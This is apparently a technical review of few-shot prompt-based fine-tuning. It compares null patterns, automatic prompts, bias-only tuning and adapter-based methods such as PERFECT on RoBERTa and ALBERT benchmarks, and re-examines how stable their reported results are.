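Logan and colleagues recommend combining null patterns with bias-only tuning. This is reasonable for RoBERTa, whose average score drops by only 0.1 points without the pattern. ALBERT's average drops by 8.8 points, and its BoolQ score drops by 24.4, leaving it about as accurate as a model with a classifier head (53.3%). Null patterns also lower scores sharply when all the weights are trained. RoBERTa drops by 14.2 points on RTE, again to the level of a classifier head.

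The evidence for bias-only tuning with a written pattern is more consistent. This method matches full fine-tuning on average for ALBERT and is half a point better for RoBERTa, while storing a thousandth as many numbers per task. But these results compare accuracy with only one pattern per task, so they don't show whether training fewer weights reduces sensitivity to the choice of pattern.

### Why null patterns came last in another study

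Schick and Schütze found that null patterns ranked last in their study of 23 patterns, and they explicitly contrast this result with Logan and colleagues' conclusion. Several differences between the experiments help explain the disagreement.

Schick and Schütze had no development set and used as few as ten labelled examples, which on Yahoo Questions is one per topic. A model with so little data has less chance to learn what an unexplained mask is for, though null patterns also came last with 100 examples. The tasks were also different. Schick and Schütze had models predict topics and star ratings, and avoided the benchmarks that Logan and colleagues used because they considered them unlike practical applications.

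The two studies also scored null patterns differently. Schick and Schütze averaged over all the null patterns for a task, including any with a badly placed mask, while Logan and colleagues used one per task. Webson and Pavlick had found that null patterns vary widely in performance, so the average can be much lower than the score of a good one.

Even so, the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. When all the weights are trained, Logan and colleagues' null patterns score 2.2 points lower than written ones on RoBERTa and 4.2 lower on ALBERT. They call null patterns competitive largely because they counted the datasets on which each method did significantly better than most others. By that count, null and written patterns tied on RoBERTa, with three datasets each, but on ALBERT null patterns had three and written ones had eight. Neither study found that null patterns generally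 did better than carefully written ones.

### Automatic prompts against simple written ones

Zhou and colleagues noted that papers on automatic prompts mostly compared them with a classifier head rather than with hand-written prompts. They tested AutoPrompt and DART against hand-written prompts on six datasets, with 8, 16, 100 and 1,000 examples per class and five runs each. All methods fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, so a frozen model did not limit AutoPrompt.

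The hand-written prompts did best in 13 of the 24 comparisons, DART in eight and the classifier head in three. AutoPrompt never came first. On MNLI with 100 examples per class, it scored 42.3%, compared with 74.1% for the hand-written prompt and 63.1% for the classifier head.

The results differed clearly between sentence-pair and single-text tasks. Eleven of the 13 wins for hand-written prompts came from sentence-pair tasks, and seven of those came from MNLI, which counted as two datasets because it has two test sets. On the three single-text tasks (film reviews, spam and offensive tweets), DART won seven of 12 comparisons and hand-written prompts won two. With only eight examples per class, DART and hand-written prompts each won on three datasets.

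Zhou and colleagues also gave the hand-written prompts an advantage by trying four to six pattern-verbalizer pairs per dataset, with 16 examples per class, and keeping the best. Several of the best pairs' scores reappear unchanged in the main results, which suggests they selected and evaluated the prompts on the same runs. The six pairs for QNLI scored between 50.0% and 74.1%, though some of that gap may come from the label words.

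The average pair is a fairer comparison for someone who can't tell which pair is best. On MNLI's second test set, which covers kinds of text absent from the training data, the six pairs averaged 56.4%. DART scored 59.4%, better than the average but slightly worse than the best pair (60.2%). On QNLI, DART scored 59.5%, below the average of 64.1%. DART also started from a hand-written prompt, so its results still depend partly on what a person wrote.

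With very little data, hand-written prompts were less robust than DART, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as more robust. With eight examples per class, the standard deviation over runs for hand-written prompts was 12.2 points on spam and 16.5 on tweets, compared with 5.7 and 7.1 for DART.

### Changing the words after training

Ishibashi and colleagues altered prompts after training to measure how sensitive models are to the wording used at test time. They compared AutoPrompt with a model fine-tuned on the hand-written pattern `b? | ___, a`, where a is the premise and b is the hypothesis. Both used RoBERTa-large and 200 training examples, and each result is an average over four samples of training data.

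| Test prompt | CB: AutoPrompt | CB: hand-written | MNLI: AutoPrompt | MNLI: hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.3 | 95.1 | 37.7 | 65.5 |
| Added tokens in random order | 54.2 | 92.7 | 34.3 | 59.3 |

Shuffling AutoPrompt's ten tokens lowered performance on CB by 14.1 points, even though their original order looks meaningless to a reader. Shuffling the hand-written pattern lowered it by only 2.4 points. On MNLI, performance fell more with the hand-written pattern than with AutoPrompt, but AutoPrompt was already close to the chance level of 33% and could not fall much further.

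Neither method was clearly more robust to token deletion. Removing any single token lowered AutoPrompt's CB score by 2.7 to 8.9 points. The hand-written pattern's CB score barely fell, even when Ishibashi and colleagues removed all three of its punctuation marks. On MNLI, however, removing only the comma from the hand-written pattern lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 55.4%, and removing all three marks lowered it to 52.6%. A fine-tuned model can therefore depend heavily on a single punctuation mark from its training pattern.

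Learned prompts also transferred poorly between datasets, but so did the fine-tuned models. The model trained on CB with the hand-written pattern fell from 95.1% to 43.4% when tested on MNLI.

These experiments don't show that searching for words makes a prompt fragile. AutoPrompt trained only the prompt, while fine-tuning updated all of the comparison model's weights, which may itself make a model less dependent on the exact tokens. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning a model with AutoPrompt's words and then shuffling them.

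### The choices that remain

A method without a written pattern still requires decisions about the input, and its results can be sensitive to those instead.

| Method | What it learns | What a person still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | Added words, and often label words | Number and position of the added words, order of the inputs, number of label words and candidates |
| Pattern generation with T5 | Added words | Label words, order of the inputs, rough position of the mask, number of candidates |
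| P-tuning | Input vectors | Number and position of the vectors, their initialisation, any fixed words among them, label words, learning rate, training steps |
| DART | Vectors for the pattern and labels | Starting pattern, position of the mask, weight of the second loss, learning rate |
| Null pattern | Nothing | Order of the inputs and mask, label words |

Some of these choices matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues kept a question mark among the trained vectors in their RTE prompt, after the hypothesis, and report that this one token strongly affected the result. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) reports that P-tuning performs better when the vectors do not break up a sentence, and that generating the vectors with a small network is usually more stable than training them directly. The survey also credits P-tuning with reducing the variance between prompts, but results could vary little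 across starting patterns and still vary widely across lengths, positions or learning rates.

Null patterns leave the fewest options, since one text and a mask have only two possible orders, and two texts and a mask have six. An experimenter can therefore train with every order and report the average, worst case and spread. Logan and colleagues recommend trying them all and keeping the one with the best development score. On MNLI, development scores from only 48 examples explained 79% of the variance in test scores between orders. A set that small can rank the orders only if they differ a lot, so RoBERTa was still sensitive to the arrangement of the input without the pattern's words.

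## Replacing the pattern with adapters

A null pattern removes the added words without replacing them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues leave the words out too, but add adapters, small layers that can learn from the labelled examples what the words might have contributed. Their method, PERFECT, also replaces the hand-picked label words with learned vectors, so nobody has to write a pattern or a verbalizer for a new task. On 12 datasets, models with adapters and no pattern scored higher on average than models with hand-written patterns, and their scores varied less from run to run.

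### What an adapter does

BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, networks that compute a vector for every token and revise it layer by layer. The two main blocks in each layer are an attention block, which mixes information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted an adapter after each block and trained only the adapters, the classifier head and the layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between blocks.

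An adapter takes a vector x and returns a modified version of it:

A(x) = U( GeLU( D(x) ) ) + x

D multiplies x by a matrix, which in PERFECT reduces it from 1,024 numbers to 64. The function GeLU then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. U multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to 1,024 numbers, and the last step adds the original x.

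In an invented example, x has two numbers and the adapter compresses it to one. D subtracts the second number from the first, U multiplies the GeLU output by 0.1 for the first position and 0.5 for the second, and the adapter adds these products to x. For x = (3, 1), D gives 2, GeLU turns this into 1.95, and the adapter returns (3.20, 1.98). For x = (1, 3), D gives −2, GeLU turns this into −0.05, and the adapter returns (1.00, 2.98), which is almost the same as x. The size of the change therefore depends on the input, whereas bias-only tuning can adjust only bias terms, which add the same number every time.

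If the weights in D and U start close to zero, the adapter at first returns nearly the same vector it received, so training begins from the intact pretrained model. Houlsby and colleagues found that performance was stable when the standard deviation of the initial weights was 0.01 or less, and got worse when it was much larger.

An adapter that compresses a vector of H numbers to B numbers has 2HB + H + B parameters, including biases. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set B to 64 and kept only the adapter after the feed-forward block, because this arrangement worked best. In RoBERTa-large, H is 1,024, so each adapter has 132,160 parameters and the adapters in all 24 layers have 3.17 million. The layer normalisation adds about 0.1 million and the label vectors a few thousand. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a total of 3.28 million, or 0.9% of the model's 355 million.

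Training so few parameters lowers accuracy only slightly, even when data is plentiful. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Houlsby and colleagues scored 80.0 with adapters in the larger BERT and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. Removing the trained adapters from any single layer lowered performance by at most 2%, but removing them all reduced accuracy on MNLI to 37%, the score of a model that always predicts the most common label. The adapters therefore work through many small changes that add up. Researchers are still developing the design. *SAPE* (2026), for example, proposes a new variant for large language models.

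With little data, adapters can do better than full fine-tuning. *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on GLUE tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Adapters raised the average score from 69.9 to 72.4 for BERT-base and from 75.7 to 76.4 for RoBERTa-base. The average standard deviation between seeds fell from 1.7 to 1.0 and from 1.2 to 0.8, respectively. These gains come partly from choosing the best adapter size for each task. With the size fixed at 64, the average scores were 71.2 and 76.0.

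In the same experiments, the vectors inside BERT stayed closer to those of the pretrained model after training with adapters than after full fine-tuning. The model had probably lost less of what it learned in pretraining, which may be why training was more stable. But all these models used a classifier head and at least 30 times as many examples as a typical two-class few-shot task. The experiments support the idea that adapters make training more stable, but they don't show that adapters can replace a pattern.

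### How an adapter could stand in for a pattern

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe adapters as learned, implicit task descriptions. A pattern's words are the same for every input and affect the prediction only by changing the vectors the model computes, including the one at the mask. An adapter changes those vectors directly, so in principle it could have the same effect without any words.

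He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, make this connection precise for prefix tuning, which adds trainable vectors to the attention block of every layer. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors from different positions. With the trainable vectors included, the average splits into two parts:

h′ = (1 − λ) h + λ Δh

Here h is the result without the added vectors, Δh is the weighted average of the added vectors alone, and λ is the share of attention they receive. To compute Δh, the model multiplies its current vector by one matrix, applies a softmax, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An adapter uses the same kinds of steps, but with GeLU instead of a softmax. The number of added vectors corresponds to the adapter's compressed size, so 20 vectors are roughly equivalent to an adapter with B = 20.

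Prefix tuning changes only attention, while adapters can also change the output of the feed-forward block, so adapters are more flexible in that respect. Prefix tuning is only loosely comparable to a written pattern, because its vectors stay the same for every input, whereas the model recomputes the vectors of ordinary words in each layer from the surrounding text. A question mark after a hypothesis can therefore carry information about that hypothesis to the mask, which a fixed vector can't do.

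Indirect evidence also suggests that small sets of trained parameters contain information about the task. Zhou, Xu and McAuley (2022), in *Efficiently Tuned Parameters are Task Embeddings*, trained BERT on 22 tasks with three methods that change few parameters, including bias-only tuning. They used the similarity between two tasks' trained parameters to predict whether training on one would help with the other. For classification and regression tasks, they ranked ten candidates this way. With bias-only tuning, the most helpful candidate had an average rank of 2.5, compared with 2.8 for the best earlier method and 5.5 for a random order. They did not test the kind of adapters used in PERFECT.

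A written pattern can indicate the task before any training, but an adapter has to learn the task entirely from the labelled data, because before training it returns almost exactly the vector it received. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues accept this limit and say that prompting might be essential with no examples or very few, but they claim that a few tens of examples are enough to do without it.

### PERFECT step by step

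PERFECT keeps the mask from pattern-based fine-tuning, and changes almost everything around it:

1. Add one or more mask tokens to the input, with no other words. A single text has the masks at the end, as in `The soup was cold. ___`, and a pair of texts has them in the middle, as in `Mia likes pie. ___ Mia hates pie.`
2. Run the text through the pretrained model with adapters in its layers. The pretrained weights stay frozen, apart from the layer normalisation.
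3. Compare the vector at each mask with a learned vector for each label, called a label embedding.
4. Adjust the adapters, layer normalisation and label embeddings to reduce a hinge loss, which asks the correct label to score higher than the others by a fixed margin.
5. After training, average the mask vectors of the training examples for each label, and give a new text the label whose average is closest.

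The first step still requires choosing where to put the masks. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared the validation scores of four arrangements for pairs of texts. Masks between the two texts gave the highest average, 76.0, and masks at the end gave 73.7. The two arrangements that encode the texts as separate segments gave 71.7 and 71.1. On QNLI, moving the masks from the end to the middle raised the score from 72.0 to 83.3.

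In the third step, let hᵢ be the model's vector at mask i and Lᵢₖ the embedding of label k for that mask. The score of the label is their product:

tᵢₖ = Lᵢₖ · hᵢ

A verbalizer works in almost the same way, except that it uses the vectors of existing words in the model's vocabulary. Label embeddings can take any values and start as random numbers close to zero. Each label has the same number of vectors, one per mask, which avoids the problem of label words with different numbers of tokens.

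For a training example with the correct label y and K possible labels, the hinge loss at mask i is

ℓᵢ = (1/K) Σ max( 0, 1 − tᵢᵧ + tᵢₖ ), summed over all labels k other than y

The total loss is the average over all masks and training examples. Suppose two labels have scores of 4 and 2. If the first is correct, the loss is max(0, 1 − 4 + 2) / 2 = 0, because the correct label leads by more than the margin of 1. If the second is correct, the loss is (1 − 2 + 4) / 2 = 1.5. In the first case, the cross-entropy would be 0.13, so training would keep pushing the scores apart, whereas the hinge loss produces no update from such examples.

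The last step uses class prototypes, where the prototype cᵢᵧ is the average of the vectors at mask i over all training examples with the label y. For a new text, PERFECT measures the squared distance between each mask vector and the prototypes for that mask, and picks the label with the smallest distance at any mask. For example, if the prototypes were (1, 3) for positive and (4, 1) for negative, a new mask vector of (2, 2) would be at a squared distance of 2 from the first and 5 from the second, so the prediction would be positive. The label embeddings only guide the training of the adapters and play no direct part in this step.

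The choice of loss and the use of prototypes have little effect on accuracy. Over 12 datasets, PERFECT averaged 75.6, with an average worst case of 68.1. Replacing the hinge loss with cross-entropy gave 75.1 and 67.4, and using the trained label embeddings instead of the prototypes gave 75.2 and 68.4.

The number of masks can matter more on individual tasks than on average. The average score over six datasets was 78.0 with one mask and 75.9 with ten. But using ten masks instead of one raised accuracy on the paraphrase dataset MRPC from 67.4% to 72.3% and lowered it on QNLI from 73.7% to 65.1%. For the main comparison, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the same number of masks as PET required for its longest label word.

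### Adapters in place of patterns, with the rest of PET unchanged

PERFECT changes the pattern, the label words, the loss and the prediction step at once. To test the adapters separately, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues started from PET, removed the pattern, inserted adapters and froze the remaining weights. They kept PET's label words, training loss and prediction step. If a dataset had several sets of label words, they used the first.

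In these experiments, "PET" means training with one pattern-verbalizer pair at a time, not the full PET procedure. All methods used RoBERTa-large and 16 training examples per class. Each dataset had 20 runs with adapters (four seeds for each of five training samples) and, according to Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 100 with PET. Every run lasted 6,000 steps, and the researchers used the development set to choose which saved version of the model to keep. The learning rate was 10⁻⁴ for the adapters and 10⁻⁵ for PET, which did worse at the higher rate.

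Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy, the worst case and the standard deviation.

| Dataset | Task | PET, average over patterns | Adapters, no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, two classes | 89.7 / 81.0 / 2.4 | 90.5 / 87.8 / 1.2 |
| CR | Customer reviews | 88.4 / 68.8 / 3.0 | 89.8 / 87.0 / 1.4 |
| MR | Film reviews, two classes | 85.9 / 79.0 / 2.1 | 86.4 / 83.0 / 1.8 |
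| SST-5 | Film reviews, five classes | 45.9 / 40.3 / 2.4 | 44.8 / 40.0 / 2.4 |
| SUBJ | Subjective or objective | 88.1 / 79.6 / 2.4 | 85.3 / 74.7 / 3.8 |
| TREC | Type of question | 85.0 / 70.6 / 4.5 | 87.9 / 84.6 / 1.8 |
| CB | Entailment | 86.9 / 73.2 / 5.1 | 93.0 / 89.3 / 1.9 |
| RTE | Entailment | 60.1 / 49.5 / 4.7 | 63.7 / 56.3 / 4.1 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 66.5 / 55.7 / 6.2 | 71.3 / 65.8 / 2.5 |
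| MRPC | Paraphrases | 62.1 / 38.2 / 6.8 | 66.0 / 54.4 / 5.6 |
| QQP | Duplicate questions | 63.4 / 44.7 / 7.9 | 71.8 / 64.3 / 3.7 |
| WiC | Same sense of a word? | 51.0 / 46.1 / 2.6 | 53.7 / 50.3 / 2.0 |
| Average | | 72.8 / 60.6 / 4.2 | 75.4 / 69.8 / 2.7 |

Average accuracy rose by 2.6 points and worst-case accuracy by 9.2, while the standard deviation fell by about a third. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues conclude that "task-specific adapters can effectively replace manually engineered prompts", and that the adapters learn patterns robustly, whereas PET is very sensitive to the choice of prompt.

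Almost all of the gain in average accuracy comes from the six tasks with pairs of texts, where the mean rose from 65.0 to 69.9. On the six single-text tasks, it rose only from 80.5 to 80.8. There are more ways to choose a bad pattern for a pair, because the mask can go before, between or after the two texts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues suggest that this explains why PET's results vary more on pairs. The version with adapters always puts the mask between the two texts.

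QQP shows the largest gain, 8.4 points in average accuracy and 19.6 in the worst case. The hand-written patterns for this dataset place the mask differently, and two of them suit the task rather badly (q₁ and q₂ are the two questions):

- `Do q₁ and q₂ have the same meaning? ___.`
- `q₁. Based on the previous question, q₂? ___.`
- `Based on the following question, q₁? ___. q₂`

A large gain in the worst case can also come from very few runs. On CR, average accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, but worst-case accuracy rose by 18.2. PET's worst run was 19.6 points, or 6.5 standard deviations, below its average, so it must have been a rare failure. PET also had more runs in which such a failure could occur.

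The adapters did not help on SUBJ or SST-5. On SUBJ, average accuracy fell by 2.8 points, worst-case accuracy fell by 4.9, and the standard deviation rose from 2.4 to 3.8. On SST-5, accuracy fell by 1.1 points and the spread stayed the same. The 2.7-point gain on WiC means little in practice, since an accuracy of 53.7% is still close to chance.

### The full method and its alternatives

Adding the learned labels gives the complete PERFECT method. The table compares it with PET and other ways of adapting the model, again by average, worst case and standard deviation.

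| Method | Six single-text tasks | Six text-pair tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier head, all weights | 76.0 / 67.3 / 3.4 | 63.3 / 56.4 / 4.2 |
| PET, average over pairs | 80.5 / 69.9 / 2.8 | 65.0 / 51.2 / 5.6 |
| PET, best pair | 80.8 / 74.2 / 2.4 | 68.1 / 56.6 / 4.9 |
| Null pattern, label words, biases only | 79.5 / 74.1 / 2.3 | 68.9 / 62.9 / 3.3 |
| Soft prompt, learned labels | 67.1 / 54.0 / 6.2 | 58.5 / 51.3 / 4.8 |
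| Biases only, learned labels | 81.2 / 75.7 / 2.2 | 68.7 / 59.3 / 4.5 |
| PERFECT (adapters, learned labels) | 81.6 / 75.8 / 2.1 | 69.6 / 60.5 / 4.2 |

PERFECT had the highest average on both single-text and text-pair datasets. It beat the average hand-written pair by 1.1 points on single texts and 4.6 on text pairs, and the best hand-written pair by 0.8 and 1.5. It did better than the average hand-written pair on all 12 datasets except SST-5, where it scored 42.7% and PET scored 45.9%. An ordinary classifier head did better than PERFECT on SUBJ (90.2 compared with 89.1) and MRPC (70.1 compared with 67.8).

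The learned labels contributed little to these results and do not seem to be the source of the stability. Over all 12 datasets, PERFECT averaged 75.6 with a worst case of 68.1 and a standard deviation of 3.1. The version with adapters and hand-picked label words had almost the same average (75.4), but a better worst case (69.8) and a smaller standard deviation (2.7). The two versions also differ in their loss and prediction step, but the ablations suggest that these differences matter little.

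Learned labels raised accuracy from 85.3% to 89.1% on SUBJ and from 87.9% to 90.6% on TREC, whose label words include "Entity" and "Expression". They lowered it from 93.0% to 90.3% on CB and from 63.7% to 60.4% on RTE, where "Yes" and "No" are natural answers. Learned labels may be most useful when no ordinary word fits, but the differences are no larger than the spread between runs. Starting the label embeddings from the vectors of hand-picked words did not help, and gave averages of 81.1 and 68.4 on the two groups of tasks.

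The soft prompt did worst by a wide margin. Training changed only its 20 vectors, about 20,000 numbers in total, and the learned labels. On SST-2 it averaged 70.6% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, while PERFECT averaged 90.7% with a standard deviation of 1.2. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried several learning rates and found the method very sensitive to them. Their explanation is that all the information about the task has to fit into the added vectors, which have limited influence on the rest of the model unless it is very large.

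A similar contrast appears in models that process images as well as text. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares soft prompts with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weight matrices, on object detection with ten examples. The spread between seeds was on average 7.9 times as large for soft prompts as for LoRA. The paper attributes this to soft prompts having only a few thousand parameters, compared with 175 million for LoRA.

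Bias-only tuning with learned labels came much closer to PERFECT, trailing it by 0.4 points on single texts and 0.9 on pairs, with nearly the same spread. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues take these gaps as evidence that adapters learn task descriptions better, but the gaps are small compared with standard deviations of two to five points. They also describe bias-only tuning with the null pattern, which Logan and colleagues recommend, as not expressive enough. It averaged 2.1 points less than PERFECT on single texts and 0.7 less on pairs, but on pairs it had the best worst-case result and the smallest spread of all the methods in the table.

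They conclude that PERFECT achieves state-of-the-art results while being far simpler and more efficient than earlier few-shot methods. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) later reported a less favourable result when data was very scarce. With eight examples per class, PERFECT averaged 48.7, compared with 58.3 for ADAPET, which used hand-written prompts and a large ALBERT model. With 64 examples per class, the scores were 72.7 and 73.8.

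### Training time, memory and storage

To compare the efficiency of PET and PERFECT, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both on 500 QNLI examples for ten passes through the data. Both ran on one graphics card with 40 GB of memory, with the largest batches that fitted.

| Measure | PET | PERFECT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters (million) | 355.41 | 3.28 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 20.93 | 16.34 |
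| Training time (minutes) | 23.42 | 0.65 |
| Training time with PET in batches (minutes) | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Prediction time (minutes) | 9.57 | 0.31 |

PERFECT trained 36 times as fast as the original PET code, mostly because of batching rather than adapters. The original code handles one example at a time, partly because label words can have different numbers of tokens. QNLI's label words all have the same length, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues could write a version of PET that processes examples in batches. This version trained in 0.94 minutes, and PERFECT took 31% less time. Batching is harder for PET on tasks with label words of unequal length, so PERFECT's fixed-length label embeddings give it a larger advantage there.

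PERFECT predicted 31 times as fast as PET. When label words have several tokens, PET fills in the masks one at a time and runs the model again after each, so the number of passes grows with the number of labels and the length of their words. PERFECT needs one pass per text. Some of the measured difference probably comes from batching here too, but there is no prediction time for the batched version of PET.

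Peak memory fell by 22%, far less than the roughly fivefold reduction given in the paper's abstract. The measured speed-up in training and prediction was about a third of the nearly 100-fold speed-up given there.

The clearest benefit is reduced storage. With full fine-tuning, 100 tasks require 100 copies of RoBERTa-large, or 35.5 billion parameters. With PERFECT, the tasks share one frozen copy and add 3.28 million parameters each, for a total of 0.68 billion. PERFECT also requires fewer training runs for someone who would otherwise compare several patterns, since testing five pattern-verbalizer pairs takes five times as many runs as a method that uses none.

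## What the adapter experiment does and does not isolate

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues base their claim that adapters learn patterns more robustly on one comparison, in which the version with adapters and no pattern had a worst case 9.2 points higher than PET with hand-written patterns. But the two versions also differ in the number of runs, the weights they train, the position of the mask and, on some datasets, the label words. The paper's tables and appendices contain enough detail to estimate how much several of these differences matter. The corrections for run counts, the shares of variance, and the 12-dataset averages for PET's best pair and bias-only tuning are calculations from those tables, not figures published in the paper.

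### The same number of runs on both sides

PET had up to 100 runs per dataset and the adapter version had 20. The extra runs alone lower PET's expected worst case. Assuming PET's average standard deviation of 4.2 points, this effect accounts for about 2.7 of the 9.2 points.

The correction is slightly too large, because most datasets probably had fewer than 100 runs. The appendix lists five pattern-verbalizer pairs each for QNLI, MRPC and QQP, four for each of the other eight datasets, and three for WiC. At 20 runs per pair, that makes 100, 80 and 60 runs. With these counts and each dataset's own standard deviation, the expected effect averages 2.5 points. The formula also assumes that scores are independent and normally distributed. Runs that share a training sample are not independent, which makes the effect smaller, but occasional failed runs make it larger.

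Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also report PET's best pair for each dataset separately, over 20 runs, which allows a direct comparison at equal run counts.

| Method | Runs per dataset | Average | Worst case | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET, all pairs | 60 to 100 | 72.8 | 60.6 | 4.2 |
| PET, best pair | 20 | 74.4 | 65.4 | 3.7 |
| Adapters, no pattern | 20 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 2.7 |

Against the best pair, the adapter version's worst-case gain is 4.4 points instead of 9.2, and its average accuracy gain is 0.9 points instead of 2.6. It still has the higher worst case on 10 of the 12 datasets, so the run counts explain only part of its advantage. On CR, the worst-case gain shrinks from 18.2 points to 1.2, and on SUBJ the worst adapter run is 9.9 points below the worst run of the best pair. TREC keeps its full gain of 14.0 points because PET's lowest score there came from its best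 pair.

The comparison may favour PET, since a practitioner can't be sure of finding the best pair. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues can't have picked that pair by its average test score, because on SST-2 the "best" pair averages 89.1%, less than the 89.7% for all pairs. They probably used development scores, as they did for other settings. The development sets from the five samples would still together contain several times as many labelled examples as a practitioner has.

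### Training noise and pattern noise

PET's standard deviation over all pairs includes variation between patterns, but the adapter version's does not. The figures for PET's best pair are a fairer comparison because they vary only with the training samples and seeds.

The average variance across the datasets is 21.1 for all PET pairs, 16.6 for the best pair and 8.8 for the adapter version. If the other pairs are about as noisy as the best one, only about a fifth of PET's variance comes from differences between pairs. That share is nearly half on QQP and near zero on QNLI, where the best pair varied slightly more than all pairs together. This estimate is rough, since the best pair may be unusually stable or noisy.

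Most of PET's spread therefore seems to remain when the pattern is held fixed. The adapter version has about half the variance of the best pair, but the choice of pattern can't explain that difference, because neither figure includes variation between patterns. The experiment is better evidence for less noisy training in the adapter version than for adapters making the choice of pattern matter less.

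### Removing the pattern and freezing the weights

The adapter version leaves out the pattern and freezes most of the model, and either change could reduce the noise. Several other experiments in the paper make only some of these changes, each with 20 runs per dataset.

| Pattern | Trained weights | Labels | Average | Worst case | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written pair | All | Words | 74.4 | 65.4 | 3.7 |
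| None | All | Learned | 74.7 | 66.1 | 3.5 |
| None | Biases only | Words | 74.2 | 68.5 | 2.8 |
| None | Biases only | Learned | 74.9 | 67.5 | 3.3 |
| None | Adapters | Words | 75.4 | 69.8 | 2.7 |
| None | Adapters | Learned | 75.6 | 68.1 | 3.1 |

For the second row, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues removed the adapters from PERFECT, the full method, and trained all the weights. With neither a pattern nor adapters, the model did about as well as PET's best pair on all three measures. If adapters were needed to replace the pattern, this version should have done clearly worse.

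Adding the adapters raised the average by 0.9 points and the worst case by 2.0, and lowered the standard deviation by 0.4. If the 20 runs per dataset were independent, the gain in the average would be nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real, though small. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute it to training fewer weights, because training millions of parameters on so few examples is inefficient and unstable. That explanation would apply just as well to a model that kept its prompt pattern.

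Adapters helped mainly on single texts, which also weakens the paper's argument. Adding them raised the average on single texts from 80.0 to 81.6, but on pairs of texts only from 69.3 to 69.6. The version with adapters and label words had gained most over PET on pairs, 4.9 points on average. Most of that gain must have another source, unless adapters help much more with label words than with learned labels.

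The closest comparison for the adapter version is bias-only tuning with a null pattern and label words, which Logan and colleagues recommend. Both leave out the pattern, keep the label words and freeze most weights. Bias-only tuning scores 1.2 points lower on average and 1.3 points lower in the worst case, with nearly the same spread, so most of the stability is available without adapters.

In *LiST*, Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) made the opposite change, keeping the pattern and replacing full tuning with adapters. They trained RoBERTa-large on 30 labelled examples from each of six tasks, using patterns from Gao and colleagues, five samples and no development set. Full tuning averaged 77.6% and adapters 77.7%. With a classifier head instead of a pattern and mask, full tuning averaged 60.9% and adapters 57.9%. Keeping the fill-in-the-blank format therefore mattered far more than which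 weights were trained, and adapters did not make up for its absence.

The two adapter results do not isolate the effect of format, because the adapters also differed in placement and initialisation. Wang and colleagues put theirs in the attention and feed-forward output modules and initialised them with small random weights. They report that newly inserted layers could otherwise make training diverge and reduce performance by up to 20%. They also trained the model's output layer for predicting words.

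*AdaMix* (2022) reprints the standard deviations from these experiments. They average 1.9 points for full tuning and 2.1 for adapters across the six tasks, so adapters did not make training more stable when the pattern was in place. Bias-only tuning did badly in the same experiments, averaging 68.3%, although Logan and colleagues had found it as good as full tuning on RoBERTa. The two groups' different training schedules and ways of choosing settings may explain the conflict, but neither group tested this.

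### How stable adapters are across seeds

Most research on the stability of adapters uses a classifier head and more data. The most detailed comparison is in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), who trained RoBERTa-base on 12 datasets, with 20 seeds for each of the smaller ones. The table gives means and standard deviations for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | All weights | Adapters |
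|---|---|---|
| CB (F1) | 70.0 ± 13.3 | 77.5 ± 13.2 |
| COPA | 54.7 ± 3.4 | 65.9 ± 5.4 |
| RTE | 73.8 ± 3.2 | 73.9 ± 1.9 |
| MRPC (F1) | 90.5 ± 1.1 | 91.1 ± 0.6 |

Adapters were more accurate on the two smallest datasets shown, but not more stable. They were more stable on RTE and MRPC, which have thousands of examples. The result for COPA, a task about causes and effects, is hard to interpret because full tuning scored close to the chance level of 50%, and the scores of models that learn little don't vary much between seeds. On the least stable datasets, the best and worst seeds for some methods differed by over 30 points.

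Chen and colleagues found that a given method's scores varied less when it trained fewer parameters, though they tested this only on COPA. Longer training also reduced the standard deviation after an initial rise, and at the same number of steps the deviation was about the same with 1,000 examples as with 2,000. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps with 32 examples per step, so on a two-class task every step covered the whole training set. This long training may have helped their adapters stabilize, but PET was trained for the same number of steps.

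Chen and colleagues also criticise studies that use the same data to decide when to stop training and to compute the final score. On RTE, this practice raised adapters' scores by one to two points and prefix tuning's by about nine. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing their development examples from the training data.

Newer work does not support a general rule that training fewer weights makes results more stable. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) compares full tuning with LoRA on a 60-million-parameter model that translates questions into database queries. Over three seeds, full tuning averaged 70.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, while the smallest LoRA version averaged 31.3% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Three seeds give only a crude estimate of variability, and the smallest LoRA version was also far less accurate. *An Empirical Study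 on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2024) varied the number of trained parameters in models that also process images, and found that the effect on stability depended on the method and the dataset.

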